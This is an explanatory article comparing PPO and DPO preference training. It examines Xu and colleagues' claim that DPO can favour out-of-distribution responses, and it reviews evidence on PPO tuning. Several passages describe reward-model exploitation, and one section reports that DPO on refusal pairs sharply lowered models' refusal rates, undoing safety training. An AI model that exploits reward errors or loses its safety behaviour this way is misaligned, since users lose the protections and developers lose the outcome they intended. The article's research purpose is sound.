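# "Is DPO Superior to PPO?": out-of-distribution exploitation in offline preference training

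## How PPO and DPO learn from the same preference data

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) train a language model on preferences, which are judgements that one response to a prompt is better than another. Both belong to the training stage developers call reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). With PPO, developers first train a second model to score responses, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that score highly. DPO trains the language model directly on the judgements, without reinforcement learning or a scoring model.

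In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) observed that DPO often had the best results on academic benchmarks, while the most successful products, ChatGPT and Claude, were trained with PPO. OpenAI's launch post (2022) confirms this for ChatGPT, but the claim about Claude is Xu and colleagues' own. If DPO was the better method, it was odd that the leading products in early 2024 had not used it.

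At the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, Xu and colleagues argued that well-tuned PPO beats DPO on dialogue and competitive programming. They attributed PPO's earlier weak results on academic benchmarks to poor tuning. They also argued that DPO can satisfy its training objective by favouring out-of-distribution (OOD) responses, which the preference data does not cover. Judging these claims requires knowing what the two methods compute.

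### From preferences to scores

Given a prompt x, a language model assigns each possible response y a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens (words or pieces of words). The model can therefore be treated as a policy, π(y|x). Preference training usually follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. The fine-tuned model then serves as the reference policy, π_ref. Preference training starts from π_ref and penalizes the model for moving away from it.

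Preference data consists of comparisons between responses to the same prompt. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, ChatGPT's sibling model. Labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and every two responses in a ranking formed a preference pair, with a better response y_w and a worse response y_l. The labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so a theory of their preferences has to allow for noise.

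The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, does this by turning a difference in scores into a probability:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A one-point lead gives a 73% chance of winning, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to the score of every response to a given prompt changes none of these probabilities, a property DPO depends on.

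The Bradley-Terry model cannot represent circular preferences, because no set of scores fits them. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three people, each perfectly consistent, who as a group prefer the first answer to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, each time by two to one. But standard DPO and the usual PPO pipeline both assume Bradley-Terry, so the assumption alone is unlikely to explain a gap between them.

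### PPO: score fresh responses, then take a small step

The first stage of the PPO pipeline fits a reward model r_φ, a separate network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_R(r_\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where 𝒟 is the dataset of preference pairs. The loss is small when the model scores the preferred response well above the other one. The second stage looks for a policy that earns high scores without moving far from the reference:

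$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The objective is expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses that the policy itself generates. The KL penalty is included because the reward model is fallible. In an experiment by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models correctly predicted the choices of labellers outside their training group 69.6% of the time. A policy trained hard enough to maximize such a model's score will produce responses that score well for reasons other than quality.

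Since generating text means choosing discrete tokens, developers cannot simply differentiate this objective, and they turn to reinforcement learning. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO for simulated robots and Atari games. Applied to a language model, it repeats four steps:

1. Sample responses from the current policy to a batch of prompts.
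2. Score each response with the reward model, and subtract the KL penalty.
3. Estimate the advantage, which is how much better the outcome was than expected. The expectation comes from a value function, another network that learns to predict the reward.
4. Make tokens with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, within a limit.

The limit works through the ratio ρ between a token's new probability and its probability at the moment of sampling. With advantage A, PPO maximises the average of

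$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

With ε at 0.2, once a good token's probability has risen by a fifth, raising it further does not improve the objective until the next batch. Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the method on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The version with clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, while the version with no limit averaged −0.39.

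Clipping limits how far each update moves the policy from the one that produced the latest batch, while the KL penalty discourages drift from π_ref over the whole run. Even when every update is clipped, many small steps can take the policy far from π_ref.

### DPO: the same objective without the reward model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the same objective but avoids both the reward model and the sampling. The derivation has three steps.

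First, solve the objective on paper. For any reward r, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The optimal policy π* multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by a factor that grows with its reward, then divides by the constant Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows line by line that the objective for one prompt can be rewritten as β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π*, so π* is optimal. The formula is of little direct use because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response.

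Second, solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log Z(x) + \beta\log\pi^*(y\mid x) - \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Third, put this expression into the reward-model loss. That loss contains only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β log Z(x) is the same in both, so it cancels. Write π_θ for the policy in training. What remains of the reward is then a score that comes from the policy's own probabilities, s_θ(x,y) = β log[π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], and the DPO loss is the reward-model loss with this score in place of r_φ:

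$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x_i,y_{w,i}) - s_\theta(x_i,y_{l,i})\big)$$

where the sum runs over the N preference pairs in the dataset.

The score s_θ, called the implicit reward, measures how much more probable a response is under the DPO policy than under the reference policy. Each training step raises the probability of y_w relative to y_l, and Rafailov and colleagues point out that the update is strongest for pairs that the implicit reward currently ranks in the wrong order.

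The smaller β is, the further the policy must move from the reference to fit the same preference. With β at 0.1, reaching 90% confidence that y_w beats y_l requires the policy to raise the odds of y_w against y_l by a factor of 9 to the power 10, about 3.5 billion, compared with the reference. With β at 1, a factor of 9 is enough. Small changes per token can produce the larger factor, because a response's probability is a product over perhaps hundreds of tokens.

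The derivation guarantees that PPO and DPO share an objective, but not that they reach the same policy. The final loss replaces π*, the optimal policy for a particular reward, with π_θ, which is whatever policy the optimiser reaches. Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference between the methods to this substitution, which drops the requirement that the policy be optimal. By a theorem of Xu and colleagues, DPO therefore has a larger set of solutions than PPO.

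### Where the reference policy has a hold

PPO evaluates the KL penalty on responses that the current policy generates, while DPO's loss contains only the responses in the dataset. The later arguments depend on this difference between the two formulas.

If training has made a response that appears in no preference pair a thousand times more probable than it was under π_ref, PPO penalizes that response by β times the logarithm of 1,000, or about 6.9β, when the policy samples it. The response then needs a correspondingly high score to remain that probable. DPO does not penalize it directly, because no term in the loss refers to it. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint in DPO as implicit and traces it to the reference model's place in the loss. In that loss, π_ref is evaluated only on y_w and y_l. Training on those two does change the probabilities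 of other responses, since one network produces all the probabilities and they must sum to one, but the loss does not measure those changes.

PPO's advantage here is limited because the penalty measures distance from π_ref, not quality. PPO still depends on the reward model to score unfamiliar responses sensibly, and that model was trained on the same preference pairs as DPO.

### Two contrasts that often run together

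PPO and standard DPO differ in two ways. PPO trains online, on responses freshly sampled from the model in training, while standard DPO trains offline, on a fixed set of responses from before the run. PPO also uses a separate reward model, while DPO's reward is implicit in the policy. People often describe the choice between them as online versus offline training, which covers only the first difference. A method can change where the responses come from without changing the kind of reward, and vice versa.

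In DPO-Iter, Xu and colleagues' version of iterative DPO, the latest model generates new responses, a learned reward model labels them as better or worse, and a round of DPO trains the model on the new pairs. For programming problems, test cases can label the responses instead.

| Method | Responses used in training | What judges them | Reward in the policy's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, usual form | Fresh from the current policy | Separate reward model | Explicit score |
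| PPO on programming problems | Fresh from the current policy | Test cases | Explicit score, no learned model |
| DPO | Fixed dataset | Labellers, before training | Implicit |
| Iterative DPO | Fresh each round, fixed within it | Reward model or test cases | Implicit |

Iterative DPO is therefore online between rounds but offline within each round, and it can use a separate reward model for labelling while keeping the implicit reward in its loss. This makes it the natural comparison for testing whether PPO's edge comes from fresh responses. The comparison is imperfect because moving from DPO to iterative DPO can add a reward model as well as new responses, and in Xu and colleagues' version each round also uses the previous round's model as its new reference policy, π_ref.

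Calling PPO "online" also doesn't mean that it uses fresh human judgements. It can run for thousands of updates on a reward model trained only on old labels. Most of the comparisons used for InstructGPT were of responses from supervised models, with some from PPO policies, and OpenAI reports repeating reward modelling and PPO several times for ChatGPT. ChatGPT therefore differs from an academic model trained once on a public dataset in much more than the algorithm.

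Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO, had already recognized part of the problem. In their method, developers sample both responses in each pair from π_ref and then collect labels. In practice, people reuse public datasets whose responses may come from another model, which creates distribution shift, a mismatch between the responses in the data and those the model itself produces. When the model that generated the responses is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues advise first fitting π_ref to the preferred responses to reduce the mismatch.

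### The evidence before April 2024

The case for DPO began with the paper by Rafailov and colleagues that introduced it. In a test on Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's did so 57% of the time, each at its best sampling temperature. In a control task with film reviews, DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO had access to the true reward. However, the models had at most 6 billion parameters, and the dialogue comparison had no working PPO baseline. Rafailov and colleagues could not get a public PPO model to outperform its base model, so they used another method as a stand-in. That failure is at least consistent with Xu and colleagues' complaint about tuning.

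Developers took a few months to adopt DPO. Zephyr-β in October 2023, and then Tülu 2 at 70 billion parameters, showed that DPO could produce strong open models, once developers had found that it needed unusually low learning rates. But the developers of Starling, a 7-billion-parameter model, saw no significant gain from DPO in preliminary tests and chose an online method, though their starting model had already been through a form of offline preference training. Nvidia also reported that PPO performed slightly better than DPO.

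Lambert, who had worked on Tülu 2, reviewed these results in a December 2023 Interconnects post, *Do we need RL for RLHF?*, and thought none of them were conclusive. Nvidia's DPO runs used a learning rate of 9e-6, about 18 times the 5e-7 he cites from runs that worked. He attributed the success of Zephyr and Tülu more to data and hyperparameters than to the choice of optimiser. If he was right, bad tuning was a problem for both methods, and Xu and colleagues' second claim, that PPO had not been tested fairly, could also be made about DPO.

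Xu and colleagues' first claim concerned the effect of unfamiliar responses, which hardly anyone had measured. Rafailov and colleagues had left open the question of how DPO generalises out of distribution compared with an explicit reward. They tested the Reddit-trained models on news articles, where DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26%. But that test changed the prompts, and unfamiliar responses can turn up even when the model has trained on the prompt.

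## The argument that DPO can favour responses outside its data

Xu and colleagues' case against DPO starts with a theorem comparing the policies each method can produce from a fixed preference dataset. The PPO set contains every policy that can result from fitting a reward model to the data as well as possible and then maximising the KL-penalised reward exactly. The DPO set contains every policy that minimises the DPO loss. Xu and colleagues state in Theorem 4.1 that the PPO set is a proper subset of the DPO set, so DPO can produce every policy PPO can, as well as some that PPO cannot.

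### Why every PPO solution is also a DPO solution

A policy's DPO loss is the reward-model loss of its implicit reward, so it cannot be lower than the loss of a best-fitting reward model. The policy that maximises such a model's KL-penalised reward reaches this minimum, because its implicit reward equals the model's score up to a constant for each prompt, which cancels in every comparison.

If PPO produces a policy that exploits an error in the reward model, that policy also minimises the DPO loss. Xu and colleagues conclude from this that leaving out the reward model does not protect DPO from that model's errors.

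### The extra solutions

To show that DPO has solutions PPO lacks, Xu and colleagues use an example with no prompt and three possible responses. The reference policy gives y₁ and y₂ a probability of 0.5 each and y₃ a probability of 0. The dataset contains one pair, in which y₁ beats y₂. If a and b are the probabilities that the trained policy gives y₁ and y₂, the DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

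The loss reaches its minimum of zero whenever b is 0 and a is not. The policies (1, 0, 0) and (0.1, 0, 0.9) both meet this condition, but the second gives y₃ 90% of the probability even though y₃ appears in no comparison. PPO cannot produce the second policy, because its optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by a finite factor that depends on the reward, and the reference probability of y₃ is zero.

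The example is correct, but PPO is protected only because the reference policy gives the response outside the data zero probability. Language models do not produce such zeros, because they compute token probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates a score for each token and divides by the total. Every token, and hence every response, therefore has positive probability.

### When the reference policy rules nothing out

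The example changes if y₃ starts at 1%. The numbers below follow from Xu and colleagues' own equations, with β at 0.1.

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 |
| Policy A | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Policy B | 0.098 | 0.001 | 0.901 |
| Rewards that lead PPO to A | 0.46 | 0 | 0.39 |
| Rewards that lead PPO to B | 0.46 | 0 | 1.07 |

Policy B gives y₁ and y₂ a tenth of the probability they have under policy A and moves the rest to y₃. The ratio b/a is the same under both policies, so both have a DPO loss of about 0.49. Adding the same constant to the log-probabilities of y₁ and y₂ leaves the loss unchanged, a property that Guo, Li and Chen (2025) call likelihood underdetermination in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*. If labellers preferred y₁ about 61% of the time, both policies would fit their preferences perfectly.

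PPO can now reach policy B as well. The two sets of rewards in the table fit the only pair in the data equally well, so training a reward model on that pair doesn't favour either set. Policy B would earn an average reward of 1.01, minus a penalty of about 0.39 for its distance from the reference, which leaves about 0.62. Policy A would earn 0.46 from the same reward model, minus a penalty of 0.06, which leaves only 0.40.

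The same reasoning works for any policy that gives every response a positive probability. Its implicit reward is finite, and PPO run to completion on that reward returns the same policy. DPO and PPO then have the same set of solutions, provided the reward model can represent that reward. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) proves a related theorem that online and offline training give the same solution when optimisation is exact, there is no reference policy, and the reward models and policies can express the same rewards.

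DPO can favour responses outside its data even when π_ref gives every response a positive probability. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) includes a proof, under its assumptions, that a policy then minimises the DPO loss if it drives the probability of every rejected response to zero and keeps that of every preferred response above zero. The remaining probability can go to any responses outside the data. Xu and colleagues are therefore right that the DPO loss permits bad policies, but they have not shown that PPO excludes them when the reference policy is a language model.

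### Coverage and the size of the reward error

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, object to the original construction on other grounds. The construction assumes that y₁ always beats y₂, which under the Bradley-Terry model requires an infinite difference in reward. It also lets DPO's implicit reward be wrong by any amount. Real preferences are noisy, and a reasonably accurate implicit reward might prevent DPO from favouring responses outside its data.

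Proposition 4.1 of "Is DPO Superior to PPO?" shows that DPO can shift probability to unfamiliar responses even when its implicit reward is nearly accurate on familiar ones. Suppose the reference policy covers only y₁ and y₂, and DPO's implicit reward is slightly too low on both. A small β turns this slight error in reward into a larger error in probability. With β at 0.1, an error of 0.01 multiplies both probabilities by e^(−0.1), or about 0.905, and the missing 9.5% has to go to y₃, the only other response. Since π_ref gives y₃ no probability, the KL divergence is infinite and the policy's value under the shared objective is minus infinity.

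That infinity again depends on a zero in the reference policy. A more useful part of Song and colleagues' analysis goes beyond whether responses are in the reference policy's support and measures coverage with the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). Global coverage means that this ratio stays below some constant for every policy and every response. Local coverage requires this only for policies within a given KL divergence of π_ref. They prove that DPO's shortfall from the optimal policy is at most proportional to the global constant times the square root of its reward error. For PPO-style training, the bound uses the local constant, which is never larger than the global one.

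A language model technically has global coverage, but the constant is so large that the guarantee is useless. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰ under π_ref. A policy that always gave that response would make it about 10³⁰ times as likely as π_ref does, so the constant must be at least that large.

PPO gets the weaker requirement because its KL divergence has a limit. If every reward lies between −R′ and R′, then

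$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{PPO}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{2R'}{\beta}$$

PPO could stay at π_ref and incur no penalty. Moving away can improve the average reward by at most 2R′, so the optimal policy's penalty is at most 2R′. Song and colleagues acknowledge that without a limit on rewards, their counterexample to DPO also applies to PPO-style training, because an unbounded reward for y₃ would draw all the probability to it. They consider this unrealistic, since developers commonly clip or normalise rewards, while DPO's implicit reward has no comparable limit.

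The bound can still be too loose to help. In the three-response example, with rewards of up to 1.07, it allows a KL divergence of about 21, so it does not rule out policy B, whose divergence is only 3.9. Song and colleagues warn that a policy with a modest KL divergence can still have an exponentially large ratio on particular responses. Their result gives PPO a better worst case than DPO but does not guarantee that PPO avoids unfamiliar responses.

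To discourage the model from favouring responses outside its data, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO) keeps the DPO loss on the fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty computed on fresh, unlabelled responses from the current policy. On Reddit summaries judged by GPT-4, HyPO's win rate was 50.5% compared with DPO's 44.4% at 2.8 billion parameters, and 46.4% compared with 42.2% at 1.4 billion. HyPO also had a lower KL divergence than DPO, at 49 compared with 69 for the larger model and 27 compared with 45 for the smaller. PPO still had a higher win rate than HyPO.

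### Whether probability really moves to unseen responses

Even if a bad policy minimises the DPO loss, training may never reach it. Xu and colleagues tested whether it does, using eight prompts, eight responses and small neural networks. Each prompt had one best response, and the data covered only a few pairs per prompt. DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated responses outside its data, but PPO kept their probability low and learned the optimal policy. This supports Xu and colleagues' view of the KL penalty, although such a small problem gives little evidence of how often the same thing happens in a language model.

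Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, criticise the theorem for describing only the endpoint of training. The three-response example shows that the path training takes also matters. Suppose the model has a separate adjustable score for each response and converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the scores of y₁ and y₂, so gradient descent raises one, lowers the other by the same amount and leaves the score of y₃ unchanged. Starting from π_ref, training reaches a loss of 0.49 at about (0.988, 0.010, 0.002). The unseen response has become less likely, even though policy B would have achieved the same loss.

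A neural network uses shared parameters to compute the probabilities of all responses, so training on y₁ and y₂ also raises or lowers the probability of y₃, depending on what the network has learned. Yan and colleagues tracked these changes in a small network with four prompts and ten responses, two of which never appeared in the data. The preferred responses gained probability at first, but later both they and the rejected responses lost probability to the unseen ones. The experiment exaggerates the effect, as Yan and colleagues acknowledge, because it reuses the same pairs many times, while developers typically train a language model with DPO for a single pass through the data.

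Yan and colleagues blame an imbalance in the gradient. As a rejected response's probability approaches zero, the loss becomes far more sensitive to that probability than to the preferred response's. *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) calls the same imbalance the root cause of DPO's tendency to overestimate OOD responses. The imbalance is probably not the whole explanation. The example with separate scores has the same imbalance in sensitivity to probabilities, yet the two scores change by equal and opposite amounts and the unseen response still loses probability. Ma and colleagues also assume that updates to different responses barely interact, which leaves out the main way training on one response could affect another.

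The fall in probability also occurs in language models. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, found that the combined probability of the preferred and rejected responses fell during DPO training. They argue that the loss encourages this, because DPO can lower it by making the rejected response less likely without making the preferred one more likely.

Probabilities sum to one, so any probability the pair loses must go to other responses. Those responses are not necessarily out-of-distribution in a worrying sense. For example, a preferred answer could lose probability to a paraphrase of itself. Any particular long response has a tiny probability, so nearly all of the model's probability was already on unseen wordings.

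Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, studied which responses gain probability when the preferred response loses it. They call this loss likelihood displacement. It is benign if the responses that gain are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. To make the outcome easy to interpret, they trained models on a single prompt with single-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the gains went to harmless variants such as "yes".

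In their explanation, a model represents each token as a vector, and a token's score depends on how well its vector aligns with the model's internal state. DPO moves that state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. When the two tokens have similar meanings, much of what their vectors share cancels out. The remaining direction may have little to do with the preferred token and may happen to favour its opposite.

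The same problem can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues took models that already refused many unsafe requests, had each model generate two responses to every request, and trained it to prefer refusals. In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. Training reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% and the smaller Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. This is strong evidence that DPO can favour bad responses that a pair does not contain. It also shows that the problem can occur when a model trains on its own responses.

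However, the dataset was unusually prone to the problem. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs whose responses were least alike by their measure, the refusal rate rose instead of falling. They also note that developers have successfully used DPO to improve general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is often benign. None of this shows that displacement caused DPO's collapse on the CodeContest programming problems in Xu and colleagues' tests.

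Moving away from the data can even be desirable. If both responses in a pair are mediocre, a good policy should make both less likely. Song and colleagues demonstrated this with 100 artificial responses, each described by 16 numerical features that determined its reward. The preference data covered only 50 of them and left out the best one. Both DPO and an online method lowered the average probability of the preferred responses in the data and raised the probability of the best response, because the features let them generalise correctly.

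When Song and colleagues removed the shared features, DPO raised the average probability of unseen responses whose rewards were random. So the decline of y₃ in the three-response example is not a general rule, even for unrelated responses. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) also cautions that the DPO loss contains no explicit signal to raise the probability of a good response that is missing from the data. Any improvement or harm outside the data therefore has to come through generalisation.

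### Neighbouring failures

OOD exploitation under DPO resembles reward-model exploitation under PPO, and in the three-response example both can lead to policy B. PPO reaches policy B only if the reward model overrates y₃. If the reward model scored y₃ at 0.23, halfway between the other two, PPO would end at about (0.988, 0.010, 0.002), the same policy DPO reached with separate scores. Either method can fail if a network trained on y₁ and y₂ generalises badly to y₃.

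PPO samples y₃ as it becomes more likely, so developers can read the samples, cap suspicious scores or collect new comparisons. With standard DPO, the drift can go unnoticed until someone tests the model.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, describe a failure that involves only responses in the training data. The DPO loss can fall as the policy raises the odds of the preferred response relative to the reference policy, even if the policy still favours the worse response in the pair. Suppose π_ref is 50 times as likely to give the worse response as the better one, the better one has a reward one point higher, and β is 1. The policy that maximises the KL-penalised reward is still about 18 times as likely to give the worse response.

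Yang and colleagues recognise that PPO has the same optimum, and DPO fitted exactly to Bradley-Terry preferences would reach the same odds. Their objection to DPO specifically is that its gradient weakens as the odds improve, so training may stall before the policy gives the better response a higher probability than the worse one. Covering more responses would not fix this, because both responses are already in the data. They instead add a margin to the loss, so that the policy must improve further on the reference policy. The margin is larger when the reference policy gives either response a low probability. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, this raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate from 25.1% with DPO to 26.6%.

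## What Xu et al. tested and what their comparison leaves open

Xu and colleagues compared DPO and PPO on two dialogue datasets and two sets of programming problems. They used one of the dialogue datasets, SafeRLHF, to test how distribution shift affects DPO.

### Distribution shift in safety training

SafeRLHF contains more than 30,000 expert comparisons. Its labels record which of two responses is more helpful, which is safer, and whether each is safe. Xu and colleagues merged these labels into one preference, choosing the more helpful response if both were safe and the safer one otherwise. They started from a Llama 2 7B model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and scored the results with SafeRLHF's published evaluation models. Helpfulness scores are relative to Beaver, a model released with the dataset, so zero means equally helpful.

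| Training | Helpfulness | Safety rate |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca only | −2.62 | 41.6% |
| DPO from the Alpaca model | −4.19 | 55.4% |
| DPO after SFT on SafeRLHF's safe responses | −1.62 | 71.8% |
| Same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 2.46 | 80.8% |
| Same, also without pairs of two safe responses | −2.86 | 95.8% |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | −3.22 | 86.7% |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | −3.26 | 99.9% |
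| PPO from the Alpaca model | 1.69 | 99.5% |
| PPO after SFT on SafeRLHF's safe responses | 4.47 | 99.6% |

DPO's safety rate rose from 55.4% to 71.8% when it started from a model that had already been trained to imitate SafeRLHF's safe responses through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Xu and colleagues attribute the gain to a smaller distribution shift, but this SFT also makes a model safer before DPO begins. Their main results list a Llama 2 SFT model, probably the same one, with a safety rate of 52.1%. If so, DPO added about 20 points to the better starting model's safety rate and 14 to the worse one's, which means much of the improvement came from SFT itself.

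After the pairs of two unsafe responses were removed from the training data, DPO became more helpful than PPO trained from the Alpaca model, though it was much less safe. Removing the pairs of two safe responses as well made DPO safer, but it lost its helpfulness because those were the pairs that rewarded being helpful. PPO trained on the same twice-filtered data also suffered. It often refused to answer, and DPO did better on helpfulness, harmfulness and safety rate, although DPO had the advantage of the extra SFT. Xu and colleagues' headline comparison is between DPO trained on the twice-filtered data and PPO trained on all of the data, which makes DPO look less helpful than it was with lighter filtering.

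Iterative DPO reached a safety rate of 99.9% by the third round, while its helpfulness stayed near −3 throughout. Training on fresh responses thus closed the safety gap with PPO but not the helpfulness gap.

A second test of the starting model's effect used APPS, a set of programming problems with test cases at introductory, interview and competition level. It measured pass@5, the share of problems that at least one of five generated programs solves. When training started from the pretrained 13-billion-parameter Code Llama, DPO averaged 0.24% and PPO 13.8%; when it started from the same model after SFT, they averaged 12.8% and 15.1% respectively.

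DPO's 12.8% is little improvement over the SFT model, which scored about 12.7% when the three levels are weighted by their number of test problems. The pretrained model averaged about 8.5% with a few examples in its prompt, so DPO seems to have destroyed most of an ability the model already had. This is the clearest sign in any of the experiments that DPO needs a starting model close to its data.

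### The PPO recipe

To correct the poor tuning they blamed for PPO's earlier results, Xu and colleagues recommend three changes.

The first is advantage normalization, which subtracts the batch's average advantage from each token's advantage and divides the result by the batch's standard deviation. This keeps update sizes steady across batches.

The second is a batch of 512 responses instead of 64. Each update follows an average over the batch, and a larger batch makes that average less noisy.

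The third is a reference model that slowly follows the policy. Its parameters are an exponential moving average (EMA) of the policy's, which gives recent values more weight. The KL penalty then discourages sudden movement more than total movement. Xu and colleagues reason that a fixed reference can hold the policy too close to the SFT model on hard tasks. But a moving reference also weakens the theoretical protection PPO gets from the penalty, because the policy can eventually move far from the original model.

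Xu et al. added the changes one at a time, using Llama 2 7B for dialogue and Code Llama 34B for programming. The dialogue score comes from a reward model not used in training. CodeContest is a harder set of competition problems, and pass@1k allows 1,000 attempts at each problem.

| | Dialogue reward | APPS introductory | APPS interview | APPS competition | CodeContest pass@1k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
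| SFT | 0.532 | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 12.0% |
| PPO, batch of 64 | 0.706 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% | 7.7% |
| + advantage normalization | 0.716 | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| + large batch | 0.716 | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| + moving reference | 0.718 | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% | 21.4% |

Normalization produced the largest gain in every column where the gains differ noticeably, although Xu et al. credit the large batch with the most significant benefit. On introductory problems, normalization accounts for 20.1 of the 26.4 points gained. But this only brought PPO back to about the level of the SFT model, and the other two changes raised it above that level. Each change was added to the previous ones, so the results do not show what a large batch would achieve without normalization.

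The three tuning changes helped on code but made little difference on dialogue, where PPO without them still scored 0.706, against 0.611 for DPO and 0.678 for iterative DPO. At least on this measure, their absence cannot explain why PPO had looked weak on academic dialogue benchmarks.

### How the recipe has held up

Much of the later evidence comes from training on mathematics and code with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO removes PPO's value function and instead compares each response's reward with the average reward of several responses to the same prompt.

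*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes advantage normalization as now a standard component of reinforcement learning for language models. Researchers disagree about whether to normalize within the group of responses to one prompt or across the whole batch. Liu and colleagues found that dividing by the standard deviation can hurt when nearly all responses receive the same reward, because the tiny divisor inflates the update. A theoretical analysis in *SeeUPO* (2026) favours normalizing across the batch, because this leaves the optimal policy unchanged, while normalizing by group breaks the convergence guarantee.

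Normalization may also matter less than the 2024 ablation suggests. *Magistral* (2025), a report on Mistral's reasoning models, compared normalization by minibatch, normalization by group and no normalization, and found no significant difference. The comparison used GRPO on a strong starting model, so it does not contradict the ablation's result for PPO with a batch of 64. But it suggests that normalization was compensating for instability in the PPO setup, and that a more stable setup may not need it.

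The case for large batches is stronger, within limits. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that raising the batch size from 128 to 1,024 lifted a detection score from 0.18 to 0.81, and that the score levelled off at 0.85 from 2,048 onwards. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) is a much larger study, with more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), it found that larger batches raise the performance ceiling but slow early progress.

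Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, help explain why the benefit of a larger batch depends on the task. In more than 1,200 training runs, PPO generally led GRPO at small batch sizes, and GRPO needed larger batches to catch up on longer and more complex tasks. They argue that a larger batch removes noise from the update but not bias, and that harder tasks tend to be noisier. This fits the 2024 ablation, in which the larger batch did not improve dialogue but helped at every level of APPS. Wei and colleagues kept advantage normalization in all their PPO runs.

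The learning rate complicates the comparison between batch sizes of 64 and 512. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, scaled the learning rate with the square root of the batch size and found that PPO learned about equally well per response with batches from 256 to 2,048. Under that rule, the learning rate for a batch of 64 should be about 2.8 times lower than for a batch of 512. Xu and colleagues report only one learning rate for the policy, 1e-5, so their small-batch runs may have done worse partly because the steps were too large. Li and colleagues did not test PPO with batches below 256, however, and their rule may fail at 64.

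Xu and colleagues split each batch of 512 into four minibatches and updated the model on each in turn. Later evidence suggests that four is too many. In the *Magistral* experiments, performance fell when a batch contained more than two minibatches, though that system also trained on somewhat stale responses, which makes the problem worse.

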